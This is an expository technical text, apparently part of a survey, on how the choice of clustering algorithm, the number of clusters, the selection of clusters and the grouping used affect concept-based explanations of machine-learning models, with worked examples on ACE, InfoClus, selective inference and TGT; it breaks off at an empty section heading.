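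Linkage matters most when the data contain outliers. *ExClus* (Vankwikelberge, Kang and colleagues, 2021) explains groups of points on a two-dimensional map, which it finds by cutting an agglomerative tree. On data about 412 German districts, single linkage produced two clusters with only a handful of districts each, and changing the method's other settings made this worse. Single linkage joins isolated points last, so the top of the tree often separates a few outliers from everything else. Switching to complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members, removed the tiny clusters. The new clusters closely matched patterns from an earlier study of the same data, such as densely populated districts with strong support for the Greens.

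The random seed can cause both errors even when k is right. For example, the points 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21 form three pairs. If k-means with k = 3 starts with centres at 0, 1 and 10, the first two centres keep one point each, while the third takes the other four points, moves to their mean of 15.5, and stays there. This splits one pair and merges the other two, giving a sum of squares of 101 instead of the best possible 1.5. Running the algorithm from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest sum solves the problem here, but the best solution becomes harder to find as k grows.

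### Fixed counts and filters

Ghorbani and colleagues chose k = 25 for ACE after trying other algorithms. One of them, affinity propagation, sets the number of clusters itself and typically produced 30 to 70, which they then reduced with hierarchical clustering. They report that using k-means with 25 clusters and then filtering them gave the best results, but they give no figures for the comparison.

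ACE keeps a cluster if it meets any of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more segments than photographs.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are photographs.

With 50 photographs, the two size thresholds are 50 and 100 segments. They must apply to clusters before trimming, because a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments. Changing k also changes the filtering, even if the thresholds stay the same. With k = 25, about 7,250 segments give an average of 290 per cluster, so an average cluster passes on size alone. With k = 100, the average would be about 73, and most clusters would also have to contain segments from enough photographs.

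*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to 10 clusters instead of ACE's 25 and uses a different layer of the network, though users can change both. Two analysts can therefore apply "ACE" to the same class but start with different numbers of candidate concepts.

A single k for all classes also doesn't account for differences between them. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method that sets k separately for each class. They run the segmentation model SAM on 400 images of the class, base k on the average number of segments per image, and cluster the segments with an algorithm that looks for low-dimensional subspaces. Only clusters with more than 50 segments count as concepts.

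This rule adapts k to the class, but the number of parts in a typical picture can differ from the number of kinds of part across the class. For example, one zebra photograph may show three zebras on grass and another a single zebra in water. The rule also makes k depend on the segmentation model, since finer segments lead to more clusters.

Setting k to the number of segments per image also affects the filter. If n images have s segments each and k equals s, then n × s segments go into s clusters, and the average cluster has n segments. In HU-MCD, the average is 400 for every class, so a threshold of 50 removes only clusters that are at most an eighth of the average size. With 50 images, the same threshold would remove a cluster of exactly average size. Grobrügge and colleagues took the threshold from ACE, which used 50 photographs and also required a cluster's segments to come from enough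 of them.

The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* lists the number of clusters and the completeness for ten classes. Completeness is how much of the classifier's weight vector for a class lies within the subspaces that the concepts span. Both values are lowest for airliners (11 clusters, 0.65) and highest for police vans (20 clusters, 0.79), and their correlation across all ten classes is about 0.82. More clusters usually span more of the space, so higher completeness does not show that using more clusters found better concepts.

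*VINE* (Britton, 2019) starts with too many clusters, then merges some. VINE explains models that predict a number, such as hourly bicycle rentals. For each data point, it draws a curve showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. It then clusters the curves by slope and describes each cluster with the single condition that best separates it from the rest, such as "Weight > 3". In early versions, some features had five or more distinct clusters, while others had many clusters with nearly identical descriptions. VINE therefore merges two clusters when their conditions use the same feature and the same direction and their cut-off values differ by at most 5% of the feature's range.

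Britton observed that a merged cluster's description was usually more accurate than the two separate clusters' descriptions were on average. But two clusters can share a description and still behave differently. Suppose predictions rise with temperature in one cluster and fall in the other. If "Hour > 17" is the best single condition for describing both, VINE merges them and plots an average curve that fits neither.

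Repeated descriptions can also help set k in advance. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) clusters a neuron's activations into ranges and labels each range with a combination of known concepts. It uses k = 5 because larger values mostly repeated the same labels over more clusters and lowered the average score. This check is only as good as the list of labels. If the list has "water" but no word for waves, clusters for the two concepts will both be labeled "water" and look like duplicates.

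### Trading information against complexity

ExClus and its successor InfoClus, which Lai, Heiter and colleagues (2025), in *InfoClus*, introduced, choose the number of clusters and the explanation together. Both start from a two-dimensional map of the data and build an agglomerative tree on it. They then split off one branch at a time, pick the most informative attributes for each cluster, and keep the version with the highest value of

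(total information) / (α + m^β).

The information from one attribute in one cluster is the cluster's size times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attribute's distribution in the cluster differs from its distribution in the full data. Here m is the number of statistics a reader has to take in. A numerical attribute contributes two, its mean and its variance. The user sets α and β.

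These settings determine the number of clusters. Suppose, for example, that two clusters with one numerical attribute each give 100 units of information (m = 4), and three clusters give 125 (m = 6).

| Settings | Two clusters | Three clusters | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1.5 | 12.50 | 8.50 | two |
| α = 50, β = 1.5 | 1.72 | 1.93 | three |
| α = 50, β = 2 | 1.52 | 1.45 | two |

With a large α, the first few statistics add almost nothing to the penalty, and a large β increases the penalty for each additional one. The analyst then has to decide how much detail the reader can handle instead of how many clusters to use. This is sensible for an explanation, but the answer depends on the reader and doesn't show how many groups the data contain.

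On census data, Vankwikelberge and colleagues got almost no clusters with α = 0, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the number of clusters changed almost uncontrollably with α. They describe tuning as trial and error. Lai and colleagues report more stable results for InfoClus on measurements of 2,500 mouse cells, where the clusters changed little for α between 250 and 2,500 and β between 1.4 and 1.6. They recommend a β of about 1.5 and an α between a tenth of the number of data points and the full number. This range for α is still wide, and in their three case studies α was about 60%, 12% and 10% of the number of points.

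The time limit in InfoClus also restricts the number of clusters. Each round of the search adds one cluster. On the mouse cells, a five-second limit allowed nine rounds, so InfoClus compared versions with two to ten clusters and chose the one with six. With 20,000 cells, a round took 6.1 seconds on average. The same limit can therefore lead to fewer clusters on a slower computer or a larger data set.

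Lai and colleagues also tried k-means in place of the tree, with every k from 3 to 32. The best k-means ratio was 5.39, compared with 5.61 for the tree. The scores are only 4% apart, but the groupings clearly differ. K-means split one continuous block of cells into three and put several disconnected groups into one cluster.

### Silhouette, prediction strength and resampling

Since the k-means sum of squares can't select k, analysts use other criteria, each of which assumes something about what a good cluster is.

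A point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The analyst picks the k with the highest average silhouette. This method assumes that clusters are compact and well separated, much as k-means does. For the two parallel rows of points from the previous section, the split by row scores 0.24 and the split into left and right halves scores 0.44. A silhouette that favours the k-means solution therefore doesn't independently confirm it.

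The silhouette score also can't detect that there are no groups, because it is undefined for a single cluster. For example, splitting the evenly spaced points from 1 to 10 into 1–5 and 6–10 gives a score of 0.56, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure.

Prediction strength tests whether clusters reappear in new data. The analyst splits the data in half, clusters each half with the same k, and assigns each point in the second half to the nearest centre from the first. For each of the second half's own clusters, the analyst then calculates the share of its pairs of points that were assigned to the same centre. The lowest share is the prediction strength, and analysts usually choose the largest k that keeps it above 0.8 or 0.9. Because the lowest share is used, one unreliable cluster is enough to reject a k. The method assumes that every real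 group is large enough to appear in both halves, so a rare concept may fail the test. It also needs a rule for assigning new points, which agglomerative clustering lacks.

To choose k by stability under resampling, the analyst draws many random subsets, clusters each one, computes the ARI between pairs of clusterings on the points they share, and picks the k with the highest average. This assumes that real groups recur and accidental ones don't, which is often wrong for k-means. Points spread evenly along a band form no groups, but k-means cuts the band in nearly the same places in every large sample, so k = 2 and k = 5 can both look stable. Points that fill a disc evenly also form no groups, but there k = 2 looks unstable because the cut can run at any angle. High stability means that the algorithm has a clear best solution for that k, which can include merged concepts. For example, two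 similar concepts that both lie far from a third will merge at k = 2 in every sample.

All three criteria depend only on distances between points, not on the model's output. The completeness scores in GCExplainer do depend on the target classes, and they were much lower at k = 5 than at 10 or 15.

### Silhouettes from different spaces

Analysts often change the representation along with k, for instance by comparing ten clusters on raw activations with twenty after UMAP. They cannot choose between such clusterings by picking the higher silhouette score, because the score depends on how the points are spaced in each representation as well as on how well they are grouped.

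Suppose six points have the true groups {a,b,c} and {d,e,f}. In one space, they lie at 0, 1, 2 and 4, 5, 6, and the algorithm finds the right groups with an average silhouette of 0.65. In another space, a and b lie at 0 and 1, and the other four lie at 20, 21, 22 and 23. The algorithm now wrongly groups c with d, e and f, but the average silhouette rises to 0.93.

Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, prove a general version of this. They study methods that train a network to embed the data and cluster it, so every run produces its own space. An index such as the silhouette can rank all groupings correctly within each of two spaces and still give the wrong order when one grouping is scored in the first space and another in the second. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions, such indices shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. An analyst who compares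 raw activations with a two-dimensional map may therefore favour the map only because it has fewer dimensions.

Wang and Ye tested what this means for choosing k. They ran two clustering methods, JULE and DEPICT, on collections of images with ten values of k each. They then ranked the results using the silhouette in different ways and compared each ranking with one based on the true labels. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely.

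| Where the silhouette is computed | JULE (8 data sets) | DEPICT (5 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Each grouping in its own space | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| Every grouping in every space, averaged | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Every grouping in selected spaces, weighted | 0.71 | 0.86 |

For DEPICT, scoring each grouping in its own space was no better than ignoring the silhouette. On a set of face images from 41 people, scoring this way gave k = 5, while scoring in the selected spaces gave k = 40. The last row is Wang and Ye's own method, which drops spaces that show no sign of separate groups and gives more weight to spaces that agree with one another. This method is not always reliable, and for JULE on images of 100 objects it gave k = 180.

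The simplest precaution is to choose one space before looking at any scores and evaluate every grouping in it. If no space is an obvious choice, averaging scores over several spaces is safer than scoring each grouping in its own. The search by Zhao and Mac Aodha compared silhouettes while the space changed. Accuracy rose during the search, which suggests that this can work, but one could not have concluded that from the silhouettes alone.

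### How much concepts vary between runs

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) measured how much concepts change when the data change. They extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images with k-means, PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each activation as a sum of non-negative parts. They then matched the concepts across subsets as closely as possible and compared their directions. On three image networks, the instability scores were 0.04–0.08 for k-means, 0.14–0.17 for NMF and 0.38–0.43 for PCA.

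These figures show variation between data samples, not between random seeds. They may also overstate how stable k-means is. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Activations in such layers are usually zero or positive, so their averages, the cluster centres, tend to point in similar directions even when the clusters are different. For example, the vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995. PCA directions are at right angles to each other, so a mismatch between them lowers the score far more. Similar centres also don't guarantee that the clusters contain the same images.

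In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) varied only the random seed when training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These networks learn a large dictionary of directions, each treated as a concept, and rebuild each activation from a few of them. K-means is the extreme case in which every activation uses exactly one direction, its cluster centre. Across four runs on activations from the vision model DINOv2, matched concepts from one common type of SAE had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of at most 0.58 to any concept in another run.

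The 2025 paper takes the average similarity of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survived and the other half are new. The average would also be 0.5 if every concept had shifted by 60 degrees. Only in the first case would an analyst have a core of concepts to trust, so the distribution of the similarities matters more than their mean.

To make the dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues require each direction to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This raised stability to about the level of classical methods, and a slightly relaxed version also rebuilt the activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs. K-means centres meet the requirement automatically because they are averages of their members, which is a reason to expect k-means to be more stable than an ordinary SAE. However, the paper's result for classical methods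 does not establish how much k-means concepts vary between seeds, because the methods it compares are two variants of NMF. An analyst can measure this variation by running k-means with several seeds at the chosen k and computing the ARI between the resulting clusterings.

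## Selecting which clusters to explain

After settling on the algorithm, k and the seed, an analyst usually has more clusters than readers want to go through. ACE shortens its list with a fixed rule about cluster size and spread, while many analysts inspect the clusters and choose which to keep. In both cases, readers see only the clusters that were kept and can't tell from them what was left out.

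### What each way of choosing leaves out

Analysts often choose clusters by plotting the data in two dimensions and outlining whatever looks like a group, as Plumb and colleagues did with cells. This misses groups that overlap in the plot and small groups inside a large cloud of points. It also handles gradual change badly. *VERA* (Poličar and Zupan, 2024) shows a UMAP plot of 4,177 marine molluscs in which adolescent animals mostly occupy one region and mature animals another. Since animals mature gradually, any outline has to split the half-grown ones. Analysts also tend to make several plots with different settings, and each can show a different aspect of the data, so the choice of plot also affects which clusters they select.

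VERA, Poličar and Zupan's method, draws the outlines automatically. The user supplies features that people can interpret. For each value or range of values, VERA estimates how densely the matching points lie across the map and outlines the area where that density exceeds a quarter of its maximum. The outlines can overlap, so they can show a transition. But the threshold, which users can change, also determines which groups of points get outlined. If the matching points form two equally spread patches far apart, the default threshold gives the patch with fewer points an outline only if it has at least about a quarter as many points as the other. VERA also draws no outlines for properties that the user didn't supply.

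Choosing the largest clusters is easy to describe and repeat, but it leaves out rare groups, such as the 30 watermarked images in the previous section, no matter how important they are. The choice also depends on k. For example, if the three largest clusters have 400, 300 and 250 points, an explanation of the top two includes the most common concept. If a larger k splits the cluster of 400 into two clusters of 200, the top two are now the clusters of 300 and 250, and the explanation omits that concept.

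Ranking clusters by a score leaves out those that lack the property it measures. A silhouette ranking, for example, puts elongated clusters near the bottom. The top clusters' scores also tend to be too high. If 1,000 clusters all have the same true score and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest measured score will be about 3.2 above the true one. The same bias occurs when an analyst ranks clusters of a model's errors by error rate. Scoring the chosen clusters again on fresh data removes this bias, but it doesn't recover the clusters that ranked too low to be chosen.

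An analyst who explains only the clusters that look meaningful leaves out the ones they can't name. A model may well rely on patterns that people don't notice or have words for, so this selection will make the model look more human than it is.

### Large clusters in data that cluster well

The data and clusters that Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) chose for *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* limit their conclusions. A counterfactual here is a changed version of one data point that the clustering would put in a different cluster. For instance, it could show a shopper which purchases would move them into the group that gets premium offers.

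Their search looks for a candidate with a high product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of features left unchanged, the similarity to the original point, and a score for reaching the target cluster. In the baseline method, the last number is 1 inside the target cluster and 0 everywhere else. The product is then 0 for every candidate that hasn't arrived, so the search gets no hint about which way to go. Spagnol and colleagues replace this hard score with a soft one that rises as the candidate gets closer. For k-means it is

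1 − (d − min) / (max − min),

where d is the candidate's distance to the target's centre, and min and max are the smallest and largest distances among the cluster's own points. They also propose a soft score for any clustering algorithm. It trains a classifier on a sample from each cluster and uses the predicted probability of the target cluster.

They tested the scores on five data sets with HDBSCAN and k-means++, which is k-means with a starting procedure that spreads out the initial centres. They ran each algorithm only on the data sets where it performed best, judging by t-SNE plots, silhouette scores (for k-means++) and HDBSCAN's tree of clusters. Wine was the only data set used with both. From each clustering they drew ten points at random, five from each of the two largest clusters, and tried to move every point into the other large cluster. They made three attempts per point, for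 30 runs per clustering. A run counts as explained if it finds at least one counterfactual.

| Data set and algorithm | Points in the two largest clusters | Points in other clusters | Outliers | Runs explained, hard score | Runs explained, general soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means++ | 730 | 38 | none | 67% | 90% |
| Biodeg, k-means++ | 819 | 236 | none | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means++ | 131 | 47 | none | 77% | 90% |
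| Customer, HDBSCAN | 950 | 146 | 1,120 | 63% | 100% |
| Churn, HDBSCAN | 571 | 110 | 319 | 57% | 67% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 140 | 0 | 38 | 93% | 100% |

This design is defensible for comparing hard and soft scores. Both were tested on the same clusterings, and with a poor clustering it would be hard to tell whether the search had failed or the target was meaningless. The soft score did at least as well as the hard score every time. Ten points per clustering is a small sample, but the result is consistent, and the explanation for it makes sense.

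The result applies to points in large clusters, in data that suit the algorithm. In the Customer data, 57% of the points could not be selected because they were outliers or belonged to the smallest cluster. These excluded points may well be harder to explain. Outliers tend to be isolated, and Spagnol and colleagues attribute the hard score's failures to starting points that are isolated from the target. They also suggest unequal cluster sizes as a reason for the low figures on Churn, where one cluster has 497 points and the other three have between 50 and 74.

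The selection also weakens their robustness check. When they cut the classifier's sample from 20% of each cluster to 5%, the share of explained runs fell by 13 percentage points on Customer and hardly changed elsewhere. At 5%, the classifier gets about two data points from the smallest Diabetes cluster. No run started in that cluster or had it as a target, so the check could not show whether two data points are enough.

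The figures also don't show which algorithm produces clusters that are easier to explain. On Wine, the hard score explained 77% of runs for k-means++ and 93% for HDBSCAN, but HDBSCAN had set aside 38 of the 178 wines as outliers, while k-means++ had to place every wine, including the ambiguous ones. The HDBSCAN experiments are also hard to repeat because Spagnol and colleagues give the minimum cluster size as 15 in their text, but their table of clusters lists 100 for Customer and 20 for the other two data sets. Changing this setting can change the groupings, and therefore which two clusters are largest.

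### From 1,000 clusters to three circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) combined clustering, scoring and inspection by hand to look for concepts that a language model needs at least two dimensions to represent. One example is the days of the week, which a model could arrange in a circle so that Sunday lies next to Monday. Many researchers assume instead that a model represents each concept along a single direction.

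Engels and colleagues started from the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Two directions could span the plane of a circle, but nearly every point would need both to be active. Training penalises activity, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, with each point using only a few. Neighbouring directions are similar, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group them together. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's directions alone, plotted the result along its principal components and looked for shapes.

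| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the dictionary | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clustering method | spectral, 1,000 clusters requested | graph of nearest neighbours |
| Clusters formed | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by hand | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Circles presented | days, months, years | days, months |

For GPT-2, they also scored all 1,000 clusters with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes of a plot under any rotation. It is close to zero if the plot shows two independent features. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band across the plot, and it is high if the plot combines features that are never active together. A cluster scores well if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low.

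Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. Three clusters picked at random would all rank in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 tries, so the score clearly matches the selection by eye that Engels and colleagues had already made. But they had selected circles, and the score gives high values to shapes like circles, so the match doesn't show that the other 25 clusters in the top 28 are meaningful. The match also depends on how the indices are combined. When Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters by their positions in two separate lists, one per index, days came 8th, years 12th and months 105th. An analyst who inspected only the top 100 on that ranking would have missed the months.

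Readers can check only part of the ranking. Engels and colleagues describe the same plots as showing the top 20 clusters in the main text, the top 11 in the appendix, and the top 10 in the caption. The cluster for days is in the top 10, the one for years is in the top 20 but not the top 11, and the one for months is outside the top 20.

How much the selection of clusters matters depends on the claim. To show that multi-dimensional features exist, one good example is enough, however it was found, if a separate test confirms it. The researchers ran such a test on Mistral, with questions like which day is two days from Monday. In the plane that clustering had found, they moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's, and they replaced the rest of the activation with an average. At layer 8, the model then scored the answer for the new day 2.01 points higher on average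 than the original answer. With a plane fitted directly to the model's activations on these questions, the margin was 2.58. This is strong evidence that Mistral uses the circle of days. There is no such evidence for GPT-2's circles, because GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as by guessing.

The search gives much weaker evidence of how common these features are. Engels and colleagues presented three circles from about 500 inspected clusters in GPT-2 and two from about 2,000 in Mistral. They leave open whether few others exist, or whether their clustering missed others or they failed to recognise them. They also varied the settings of the Mistral clustering and found that the cluster of days still appeared over a middle range of similarity thresholds. That check followed a cluster they already knew to be interesting, so it can't show how many unrecognised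 ones appear or disappear as the settings change.

### Double dipping

After choosing two clusters, an analyst often tests which features distinguish them, as biologists do with genes. Using the same data to form the clusters and run these tests is called double dipping and, as He and Allen note, inflates the share of false discoveries.

Suppose 200 numbers come from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an algorithm splits them at the median. (K-means with k = 2 would cut in nearly the same place.) The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so they differ by 1.6 standard deviations. Within each half the standard deviation is only about 0.6, because the cut removed the values on the other side. The usual t statistic divides the difference by its standard error:

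t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19.

A t value above about 2 normally counts as significant, yet the data contain only one group. Collecting more data makes the error worse, because with 2,000 numbers t rises to about 59 while the difference stays at 1.6.

The halves differ just as the taller half of a class is taller than the shorter half, but that difference is not evidence of two populations. The halves also differ on correlated features. If a second measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, the two halves differ on it by about 0.8, with a t statistic of about 6. An analyst could mistake the second measurement for a marker of a newly discovered group, when it is only correlated with the first.

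Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem on real cells. They took 600 memory T cells, which as far as anyone knows form no subgroups in these data, and split them into three clusters using Ward's linkage. A standard test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means are equal.)

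### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues correct the test by comparing the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. To make this computable, they move the two clusters apart or together along the line between their means and keep everything else about the data fixed. They then find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters and calculate the p-value from those distances alone.

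In the example with 200 numbers, moving the halves together changes the split as soon as they meet. The gap between the 100th and 101st number is typically about 0.0125, so the corrected test considers only data sets that keep the split, which are those where the means differ by at least about 1.5835. A difference of 1.596 is not unusual among these, and the p-value is about 0.37. If the gap were 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.0004. The test's result therefore depends on the gap between the halves, which is what one would want to know about.

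For the T cells, the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues mixed three real cell types, the clusters matched the types almost exactly and all three p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. So the test can detect groups that are far apart.

The test detects differences less reliably when groups are closer together. On the bill and flipper lengths of 107 penguins, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the standard test). But it found a difference at the 5% level in only two of five pairs of clusters from different species, although the other three pairs look clearly different on a plot. The test has little power when clusters are only slightly farther apart than the minimum distance at which the algorithm finds them.

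The method also assumes normally distributed noise of known size, and a wrong value can undo the correction. If the analyst of the 200 numbers uses the standard deviation estimated within the halves, 0.6 instead of the true 1, the test reports a significant difference in about a third of such data sets instead of 5%. Overestimating the noise is safe in large samples but reduces power further. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the noise from separate data, using penguins from a different year and over 9,000 T cells that they had not clustered. *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) covers the case where no such estimate is available.

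Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extend the approach to k-means. Their comparison includes only data sets that give the same cluster assignments as the observed data at every iteration, not just the last. This makes the p-value computable, but such extra conditions tend to reduce power. Conditioning on a single run also does not account for keeping the best of several runs, which is a further choice based on the data.

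With three or more clusters, the error rate that Gao and colleagues checked in simulations holds if the analyst chooses the pair to test without looking at the data beyond the clusters themselves. Choosing the two clusters that look most different is another selection, so that error rate may not hold. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) addresses tests of several pairs. The original test compares the means of all features together, so a small p-value doesn't identify which feature differs.

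### Splitting the points or splitting the values

A more familiar precaution is to cluster one half of the data and run the test on the other. Gao and colleagues show that this also fails, because the analyst assigns cluster labels to the second half using the same values that the test will compare. In the example, one could learn the cut at 0 from 100 numbers and use it to sort 100 new ones. The new numbers above 0 again average about 1.6 more than those below, and t is about 13. He and Allen point out that splitting can also make results unstable when clusters are unequal in size, because one half may contain too few points from a small cluster.

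Sample splitting works when the test uses a variable that was not used to assign the cluster labels. For example, an analyst can cluster the images in one half of the data by their activations, assign each image in the other half to the nearest centre, and compare how often the model misclassifies the images in each cluster. This comparison is fair because the errors did not determine the cluster labels.

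Data thinning splits each value instead of the set of points. Suppose x is a measurement with normal noise of known variance σ². The analyst draws w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance, and forms x + w and x − w, which have independent noise. The analyst clusters the first set of values and tests the clusters on the second. Every point appears in both sets, so it keeps its cluster label. For the 200 numbers, the two halves of the first set do not differ systematically in the second. A similar method works for Poisson counts.

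Thinning makes close groups harder to find because the added noise doubles the variance. The clusters being tested are also those found in the noisier values, not the ones the analyst first saw. Thinning relies on knowing σ² as well. If the true variance is 1 but the analyst assumes 0.5, the two sets remain correlated and the test on the 200 numbers gives a t statistic of about 4.

Selective inference and thinning both describe a data point as a true mean plus random noise. That suits gene measurements, where measuring a similar cell again would give somewhat different numbers. It suits neural networks less well, because a network normally computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. One could treat the variation among inputs of the same kind as noise, but that requires already knowing which inputs are of the same kind, which the clustering was supposed to find out.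 For explanations of models, a separate outcome or an intervention, like the one on Mistral's circle of days, is usually a more convincing test.

He and Allen cluster two halves of the data separately, train a classifier on the first half's clusters, and measure how well it predicts the second half's. A feature is important if the prediction gets worse without it. This method suits the question of what drives a clustering better than a t-test, which tests for differences between clusters. But if two features are strongly correlated, removing either one changes little, so both can look unimportant. He and Allen therefore also developed a version that uses many small random subsets of points and features.

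### The case for choosing by hand

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to let people choose. A clustering algorithm has no information about what the explanation is for. A doctor may know that scans from one hospital came from an older machine and want to know how the model treats them, even if those scans are scattered over ten clusters and no setting of k would bring them together. People also recognise structure that an algorithm's objective doesn't describe. Spectral clustering put the directions for the months into one cluster, but a person had to notice that the months formed a circle in calendar order.

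Groups that come from domain knowledge also have a statistical advantage. Standard tests are valid for groups defined before anyone looks at the data, so the doctor can compare the two sets of scans with an ordinary t-test. The advantage disappears if the doctor draws the group on a plot of the same data, because the group then depends on the data, as any cluster does. Selective inference can't correct for this, because it requires knowing which other data sets would have led to the same group, and a person can't repeat the choice on thousands of altered data sets the way an algorithm can.

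Hand selection is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses, with a record that lets someone else retrace it. At a minimum, the record should contain:

- the identifiers of the points in each chosen group, since an outline on a plot is useless without the exact map;
- the map's coordinates and settings, and any other maps the analyst looked at;
- how many clusters the algorithm formed, how many the analyst inspected, how they picked those, and how many they kept;
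- the reason for each choice, and whether the analyst had it in mind before seeing the data;
- a random sample of the rejected clusters, in the same format as the chosen ones.

Engels and colleagues report how many clusters they formed and how many they inspected, which is a good example of the third item, but they don't describe how they picked the 500 they inspected in GPT-2. A random sample of the remaining clusters would let readers judge whether the circles are rare.

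A stronger check is to mix in decoys. A colleague shuffles each feature separately across the data points, which destroys any relation between features, then clusters the shuffled data and adds some of the resulting clusters, unmarked, to the real ones the analyst will judge. Suppose the analyst calls 5 of 50 decoys meaningful. At that rate, about 50 of 500 real clusters would pass even if none of them meant anything, so finding 60 "meaningful" clusters would be weak evidence, while finding 200 would be hard to explain by chance.

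## How scores change when the groups change

Most scores measure how well an explanation fits the groups the analyst has already chosen. Merging two groups or splitting one can therefore change the score even if the model, the data and the explanation method stay the same. The effect is easy to trace in Plumb and colleagues' method for moving one group of points onto another, because its scores have short formulas.

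### Transitive Global Translations

Transitive Global Translations (TGT) starts from a model r that converts each input x, such as a patient's medical measurements, to a point r(x) on a two-dimensional map, where the analyst marks the groups by hand. To explain the difference between groups A and B, TGT looks for one vector δ to add to every input in A, for example "raise feature 3 by 2 and lower feature 7 by 1". This vector is called a global counterfactual explanation, and it is good if r places the changed inputs where it places B.

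For one pair of groups, TGT looks for the δ that minimises

‖r(x̄_A + δ) − r̄_B‖² + λ‖δ‖₁.

x̄_A is the average input in A, and r̄_B is the average position of B on the map. The first term is small if the shifted average of A lands on the centre of B. The second term adds up the absolute values of the changes, which pushes most of them to zero. The user sets its weight, λ. After fitting, TGT can shorten the explanation further by keeping only the k largest changes.

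If an analyst fitted a separate explanation to each pair of groups, the explanations could contradict each other, because the changes from A to B and from B to C might not add up to the change from A to C. TGT avoids this by picking a reference group and learning one vector δ_i for the change from it to each other group i. The explanation from group i to group j is then δ_j − δ_i, so the reverse explanation is its negative, and explanations for successive changes always add up. With eight groups, TGT learns seven vectors, which explain all 28 pairs.

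Because of this consistency, the explanation for a pair of groups also depends on the other groups. Suppose three groups lie at 0, 4 and 5 on a line, the map leaves them where they are, and λ is 0.3. The translation from the first group to the second is 3.85 if TGT fits only those two groups, and 3.9 if it fits all three.

Plumb and colleagues compare TGT with a simpler method, the difference between means, which takes δ = x̄_B − x̄_A and does not use the model. This method cannot show which differences affect the map. If two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first, the difference between means changes both, while TGT can change just the first. An analyst who keeps only the largest change might keep the change to the feature that the model does not use.

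TGT loses this advantage when the map is linear and λ is zero, because the difference between means then minimises its objective exactly. Both methods always depend on group averages, which change when the groups do.

### Correctness and coverage

TGT's two scores count how many points find a match after the move:

correctness = share of x in A for which some y in B has ‖r(x + δ) − r(y)‖² ≤ ε

coverage = share of y in B for which some x in A has ‖r(x + δ) − r(y)‖² ≤ ε

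If a tight group lands in the middle of a wide one, correctness is high, but coverage can be low because no points land near the wide group's edges. A translation can't fix this, since it moves a group without changing its spread.

When r is linear, the correctness from A to B always equals the coverage from B to A, because the distance between x + δ and y on the map is the same as the distance between x and y − δ. The two scores are therefore identical when averaged over both directions of every pair, so they count as one piece of evidence. Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues (2021) found this for linear maps when they replicated TGT in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*. For example, both averages were 0.908 for one explanation of the Boston Housing data.

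The grouping affects these scores in four ways. It determines which points count as targets, and it determines the averages TGT uses to find δ. It also influences the tolerance ε and the number of pairs in the overall average.

The tolerance ε is a squared distance on the map, so its meaning depends on the map's scale. Doubling every coordinate while keeping ε the same makes the test stricter. Reijnaers and colleagues report that Plumb and colleagues' paper does not give the values of ε, so they took them from the code. The values are 0.75 for the Iris flower data, 1.0 for Heart Disease and 1.5 for Housing. Plumb and colleagues check ε by measuring how well each group matches itself without any translation. A point presumably can't count as its own match, since the result would then always be 1. The check depends on the grouping because an isolated point may pass in a large group and fail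 in a small one. Reijnaers and colleagues also note that a larger ε always does better on this check, so the check can't show that ε is too large.

### An example in one dimension

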